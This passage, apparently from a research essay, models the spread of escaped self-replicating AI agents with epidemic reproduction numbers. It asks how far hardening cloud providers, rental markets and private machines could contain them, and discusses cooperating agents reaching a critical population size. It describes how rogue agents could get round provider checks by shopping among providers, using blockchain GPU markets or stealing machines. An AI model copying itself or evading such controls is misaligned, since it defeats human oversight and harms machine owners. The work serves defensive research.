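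Displacement can also happen within a class. Suppose 80% of cloud providers introduce a check that no agent can pass and the rest change nothing. If each agent picked one provider at random and gave up when refused, the cloud row would shrink by 80%, far more than the 18.3% the example requires.

But an agent that fails at one provider can try another. If it tries up to $n$ providers at random, it fails only when all $n$ are hardened, so the row shrinks by a fraction $0.8^n$.

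| Providers an agent tries | Reduction in cloud copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |

An agent willing to try eight providers is enough to defeat the programme. If it knows in advance which providers have no check, perhaps because another agent has posted a list, the reduction is close to zero on the first try.

Most of the reduction therefore comes from hardening the last few providers. With five tries per agent, hardening half of the providers reduces cloud copies by only 3%, hardening 80% reduces them by 33%, and hardening 95% reduces them by 77%. The unhardened providers are best treated as a separate host type. Their limited capacity offers little protection at the start, when copies are few and free servers are plentiful, but it could matter later.

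Providers can make repeated attempts harder. If they shared the identities and payment details they had refused, an agent would need a new identity for each try. A fee or waiting period before first use would also make it harder to try ten providers, though it would cause honest customers some inconvenience.

### A chokepoint, or stolen machines?

The argument for controlling cloud providers began with concern about training powerful models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) calls computing power a "key node for oversight and control", because training the most advanced models takes so much of it that developers often depend on cloud companies. It recommends an American KYC scheme, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international version, in which large providers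 such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google would verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, log their use and refuse unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the records.

This argument is strong when applied to training, because a developer who needs thousands of GPUs in one place can buy them from only a few sellers, and a large order is hard to hide. It applies poorly to replication. An agent that needs two GPUs will probably stay below any threshold designed for training, and it can spread its copies over many sellers. Air and colleagues rented the machines for their four-machine chain from three different companies.

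Even much stricter proposals would leave room for copies of small models. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses a proposed treaty that would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. The paper acknowledges that the treaty does too little about operations split among smaller clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s would not have to be registered, but it could run eight copies of the larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested.

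One version of the chokepoint argument targets agents themselves and does not depend on size. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents carry a credential showing who authorised them, and that businesses refuse agents without one. An agent could then steal a password or sell its work and still be unable to buy a server. The credential would not prevent an agent from breaking into a device, which the proposal leaves to network security. It therefore affects the first two rows of the matrix and hardly changes the third. *Law at the Speed of AI* also argues that an unregistered agent's resources shrink as more businesses join. That is generally true, but if agents can shop around, most of the shrinking happens when nearly all businesses have joined.

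People who expect agents to use stolen machines start from the third row. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran an open-weight model on a single GPU, with nothing bought from any AI company. They call such companies' refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to it. A cloud provider's identity check is also irrelevant if the worm never opens an account. Air and colleagues similarly conclude that no single point of control can contain the spread of their own agents, and that someone has to disable every copy.

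Fixing known flaws may not keep such a worm out either. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploit stops it. Guan and colleagues' worm read public security notices while running and exploited three flaws that became known only after its model had finished training. Owners would have to install fixes faster than the worm could read about the flaws. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, expects that some agents may come to live off other people's infrastructure beyond human control. He suggests that people may need to release defensive agents that work like white blood cells, which would be a column measure for private machines.

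Hardening GPU rental markets would also be difficult if agents could rent from sellers that have nobody to run checks. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which GPU owners list their hardware on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. Agents would bid from their own wallets, and programs on the blockchain would assign the machines and handle payment. The stated purpose is to free agents from cloud providers that require human payment methods. If such a market became large, hardening ordinary rental companies would mostly push agents towards it. This is only a design so far, and the paper does not estimate how much computing power agents could obtain.

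The case for stolen machines also has gaps. Most private machines have no GPU that can run a capable model, and the experiments used weak targets without active defenders. An owner might also notice a stolen GPU running at full load all day, from the electricity bill if not sooner. For these reasons, $k_{33}$ could be well below 1. But the hardware that a copy needs may be shrinking. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a newer model on one A100 replicated more often than an older, larger one on two H100s.

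We can't yet answer this question from experience, because there has been no outbreak in which to count copies. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, points out that AI systems have already broken into other systems and out of their test environments, but that full escape is still hypothetical.

The chokepoint argument seems right for agents whose models need large clusters, and for any agents if the aim is only to keep their population small. Nobody has the evidence to show that hardening providers alone could end the spread of agents that run on small open-weight models.

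### Measurements that would decide

The most important number is $k_{33}$ with real defenders present. The experiments did not determine the share of suitable machines, the number of attempts or how long a copy lasts. Security companies could estimate how long a copy lasts from past intrusions. Decoy servers could show how often agents attack, but not how many real servers they would compromise.

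Researchers could measure displacement now, without releasing an agent. They could give an agent a task that needs more computing power than it has, have a simulated provider refuse to supply it, and record what the agent does next. It might stop, try a second provider, look for a seller that takes bitcoin, or attack a machine. Repeating this would show how many providers an agent tries and what share of agents turn to private machines. To calculate $d$ from that share, researchers would also have to measure how often those agents succeed. When a real provider tightens its checks, its competitors could compare their abuse reports from before and after, if they were willing to share them.

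The return route from private machines to paid ones, $k_{13}$ and $k_{23}$, is untested and also needs measuring. In the invented example, the population's growth depends on it. If both entries were zero, the cloud and rental copies would decline by 8% per generation without any hardening, and the whole population would eventually decline at the same rate. Payment checks would therefore matter mainly for blocking this route. To stop the spread, they would have to block about 64% of the copies that use it.

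If $k_{33}$ were about 0.4 and there were little displacement, that would support concentrating on a few providers. Hardening providers alone could not stop the spread if $k_{33}$ were above 1, whatever the other eight entries were.

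## When the required effort depends on how many copies already exist

The calculations so far treat each entry of $K$ as fixed, so a copy produces the same number of new copies whether ten copies exist or ten thousand. The entries may be higher once an infection or a population of agents is established, and the control effort needed to remove it can then exceed $1-1/T$.

### Infections that persist below the threshold

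An infection normally spreads less easily as it grows, because it uses up susceptible hosts. Dushoff, Huang and Castillo-Chavez explain in *Backwards bifurcations and catastrophe in simple models of fatal diseases* that other effects can outweigh this loss, so that the infection spreads more easily the more hosts it has. It may then persist with a reproduction number below 1, which is too low for it to have invaded. Mathematicians call this *backward bifurcation*, because the curve of steady states bends back from $R_0=1$ towards lower values.

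In one of the models that Roberts reviews, recovered hosts are $P$ times as susceptible as hosts that have never had the infection. One set of curves uses a recovery rate of 0.05 and a death rate of 0.02. When the infection is rare, there are then $0.05/0.02=2.5$ recovered hosts for every infected one. Each current infection therefore goes with a loss of 3.5 never-infected hosts and a gain of 2.5 recovered ones. Total susceptibility rises if $2.5P$ is more than 3.5, which means $P$ above 1.4. Roberts plots a case with $P=2.8$, and solving the equations for it gives these values:

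| $R_0$ | Share of hosts infected once established | Share needed to become established |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 36% | almost none |
| 0.95 | 30% | about 2% |
| 0.90 | 23% | about 5% |
| 0.87 | none, the infection dies out | – |

At $R_0=0.95$, about 50% of hosts have never been infected, 30% are infected and 20% have recovered. If each recovered host counts as 2.8 never-infected hosts, total susceptibility is 1.05, compared with 1 in a population with no history of infection. The extra 5% is just enough to raise the number of new cases per case from 0.95 to 1.

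If $R_0$ rises slightly above 1, the infected share jumps from zero to 36%, and lowering $R_0$ back to 0.95 does not return it to zero. The infection disappears only when $R_0$ falls below a turning point at 0.872.

If $R_0$ is 2 before any control, halving transmission is enough to prevent an invasion. To remove an established infection, transmission must be divided by $2/0.872=2.29$, a 56% reduction. Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz (2006), in *The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation*, derived a formula for this divisor in an equivalent model and showed that it can be interpreted as a reproduction number, though not the basic one. The divisor is larger than $R_0$ when $P$ exceeds 1 plus the ratio of the death rate to the recovery rate (1.4 here), and equal to $R_0$ otherwise. The rule $1-1/R$ therefore still gives the required reduction, with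 $R=2.29$ instead of 2. Hadeler and van den Driessche (1997), in *Backward Bifurcation in Epidemic Control*, had already found that the turning point determines the required effort in a related class of models.

A health authority may not have to keep up the higher effort for ever. At $R_0=0.95$, an infection that a temporary campaign has pushed well below 2% of hosts will die out by itself. (The 2% is only a guide, because the outcome also depends on how many recovered hosts remain.)

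Backward bifurcation does not occur in every model. The model in *Dose-limited interventions in an epidemiological model* (2026) allows it, but not at the paper's baseline values. *The Failure of R0* describes a dengue model in which it disappears when the modellers change how contacts depend on population size. Dushoff and colleagues use a model of fatal disease that is just as sensitive to that choice. When people die in that model, the survivors have as many contacts as before, spread over fewer people. This can produce backward bifurcation only if the population has several groups and the disease kills mainly in those that take up many contacts but pass on little infection.

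A cause that seems more relevant to AI agents is limited treatment capacity, which *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021) analyses. Responders who remove rogue copies also have limited capacity. Suppose each copy makes 0.1 new copies a day and responders normally remove it after 8 days, so the reproduction number when there are few copies is 0.8. If responders can remove at most 10 copies a day, a population below 100 shrinks, but one above 100 produces more than 10 new copies a day and grows, even though the reproduction number for a few copies is still 0.8. To stop the growth, hardening has to halve the rate of copying when 200 copies are running and cut it by 90% when 1,000 are running.

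### Agents that work together

Cooperation can have the same effect without any limit on the defenders. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, proposed a model of this in October 2026. They count *units*, which are active AI systems able to help add further ones. A new unit may be a fresh copy or an existing system that joins, and a controller with its subagents counts as one. The model uses these quantities, some of whose letters had other meanings in the disease models:

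| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | number of units | varies |
| $\tau$ | average duration of an attempt to add units | 1 |
| $q$ | chance that one unit's independent attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| $p(N)$ | chance that a joint attempt by $N$ units succeeds | rises with $N$ |
| $\kappa$ | average number of units added per existing unit after a success | 1 |
| $\mu$ | fraction of units lost during one attempt | 0.2 |

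If the units work independently, the population changes at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N(\kappa q-\mu),$$

and grows only if $\kappa q$ is above $\mu$. A unit lasts for $1/\mu$ attempts on average, so its expected number of successors is $\kappa q/\mu$, an ordinary reproduction number. In the example it is 0.5, and the population shrinks whatever its size.

If the units collaborate on one shared attempt, $p(N)$ replaces $q$:

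$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N\big(\kappa p(N)-\mu\big).$$

To find $p(N)$, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching a little deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. But each extra level multiplies the number of paths, so the depth that a group can reach grows only with the logarithm of its size. The chance that a joint attempt fails is then

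$$1-p(N)=\left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}(1-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate measured in a group of $N_{\text{ref}}$ units. The *collaboration gain* $\beta$ measures how much larger groups help: doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by $2^{-\beta}$. Growth begins when $p(N)$ reaches $\mu/\kappa$, which happens at the critical size

$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

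In their illustration, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, $\mu/\kappa$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.035.

| Units | Success of a joint attempt | Units added per unit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

If a laboratory tested 16 units, they would die out, but 1,000 of the same units would multiply. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. They recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and measuring how success changes.

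The model assumes a constant loss rate $\mu$, though a large population might be easier to detect. It also assumes that machines and stolen credentials never become scarce, and that the mix of unit types stays fixed as the population grows. The most doubtful assumption is probably that one success adds units in proportion to $N$. This makes sense if the group finds a flaw that every member can exploit on a different machine. If a success opened only a fixed number of machines, additions could not keep up with losses in a large population, and growth would stop.

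Evidence for the collaboration gain is also thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted $\beta$ to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, not of replication. Each curve rests on three points, and the estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069. Across that range, the critical size in the illustration falls from about 1,780 units to 88. If communication becomes a bottleneck and $\beta$ is small enough, no population can grow. If units in very large groups get in each other's way, growth may be possible only within a range of sizes, such as 761 to 2,610 units in one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples.

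### Hardening one class raises the critical size

Crawley and Tanaka do not divide machines into classes, so the following is inferred from their equations. Hardening a class removes some of the additions and so lowers $\kappa$, which raises the critical size steeply if the other numbers stay the same. Closing accounts faster would instead raise $\mu$, with a similar result.

| Share of all additions removed | Critical size |
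|---|---|
| 0 | 463 |
| 10% | about 1,040 |
| 20% | about 2,930 |
| 30% | about 11,800 |
| 50% | about 1.7 million |
| 80% or more | no population can grow |

The same calculation gives the effort needed against an existing population. Hardening has to remove more than $1-\mu/(\kappa p(N))$ of the additions, which is the usual $1-1/R$ rule with an $R$ that depends on $N$. This threshold is 10% for 1,000 units and 29% for 10,000. If cloud accounts supplied 60% of all additions and only the cloud were hardened, 16% of copies there would have to be blocked in the smaller population and 48% in the larger. Displacement would increase both figures, since a blocked copy that starts elsewhere still counts as an addition.

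The table is steep because $\beta$ is small, which makes the exponent $1/\beta$ about 29. The same sensitivity applies in the other direction. If better models raised the success rate of 16 units from 10% to 12%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 240, so the individual numbers are poor forecasts. But as long as collaboration helps, it seems that hardening too weak to stop a large population can still stop smaller ones from growing, and that it works best if it comes early.

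### What T says about a few escaped copies

$T$ still works for the problem it was designed to solve. Even with backward bifurcation, an infection with $R_0$ below 1 cannot invade, and cooperating agents below their critical size die out. One can therefore calculate $T$ from entries measured in small groups to find out whether a few escaped copies can keep spreading. If the entries are fixed regardless of how many copies exist, the threshold at 1 is exact.

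The weak point is the assumption that there are only a few copies at the start. Infections usually arrive in a new place as a handful of cases, but a company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon. About 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, though none is known to have copied itself. If a group of that size escaped together, a $T$ estimated from small tests could be too low.

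A small population can also grow for a while before it declines, as in Brouwer's example of a matrix with eigenvalues below 1. Mari (2025), in *Sufficient reproduction numbers to prevent recurrent epidemics*, warns that the usual control targets may not prevent such flare-ups, which could turn into epidemics even below the threshold. For cooperating agents, a flare-up might push the population past its critical size.

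A value of $T$ above 1 doesn't guarantee sustained spread either, because the first few copies may die out by chance. For a malaria model with many host types, *Superinfection and the hypnozoite reservoir for Plasmodium vivax* proves that extinction is certain if $R_0$ is at most 1, and that if $R_0$ is above 1, the probability of extinction from a single case is strictly between 0 and 1. For one host type with exponentially distributed infectious periods, *The Failure of R0* gives this extinction probability as $1/R_0$. With several types, it depends on which type is infected first, as *Modeling the effects of vector species composition and temperature* notes for dengue.

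The invented matrix for cloud accounts, rented servers and private machines had an $R_0$ of 1.106. Suppose that each copy makes new ones at a constant rate and faces a constant risk of removal. Let $x_j$ be the chance that the descendants of one copy on class $j$ eventually die out. These chances satisfy

$$x_j=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i k_{ij}(1-x_i)}.$$

The solution gives the probability of dying out as 89% for a copy that starts in the cloud, 91% for one on a rented server and 93% for one on a private machine. Even with no hardening, roughly nine in ten escapes would die out. If copies start in the cloud and act independently, the chance that all of them die out is only 32% for ten copies and about 0.3% for 50. A few escapes that die out are therefore poor evidence that $T$ is below 1.

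Large numbers give less protection against bad luck if the whole population depends on one shared attempt. In the example with $\kappa=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, a success increases the population by 80% and a failure reduces it by 20%. At the critical size of 463, one attempt in five succeeds, and the *average* population stays constant. But five attempts with exactly one success multiply the population by $1.8\times0.8^4=0.74$. The average stays constant only because a few lucky populations grow very large. A typical run breaks even only if about 27.5% of attempts succeed, which requires roughly 7,800 units. These two sizes are much closer if each attempt adds and loses only a few per cent of the population.
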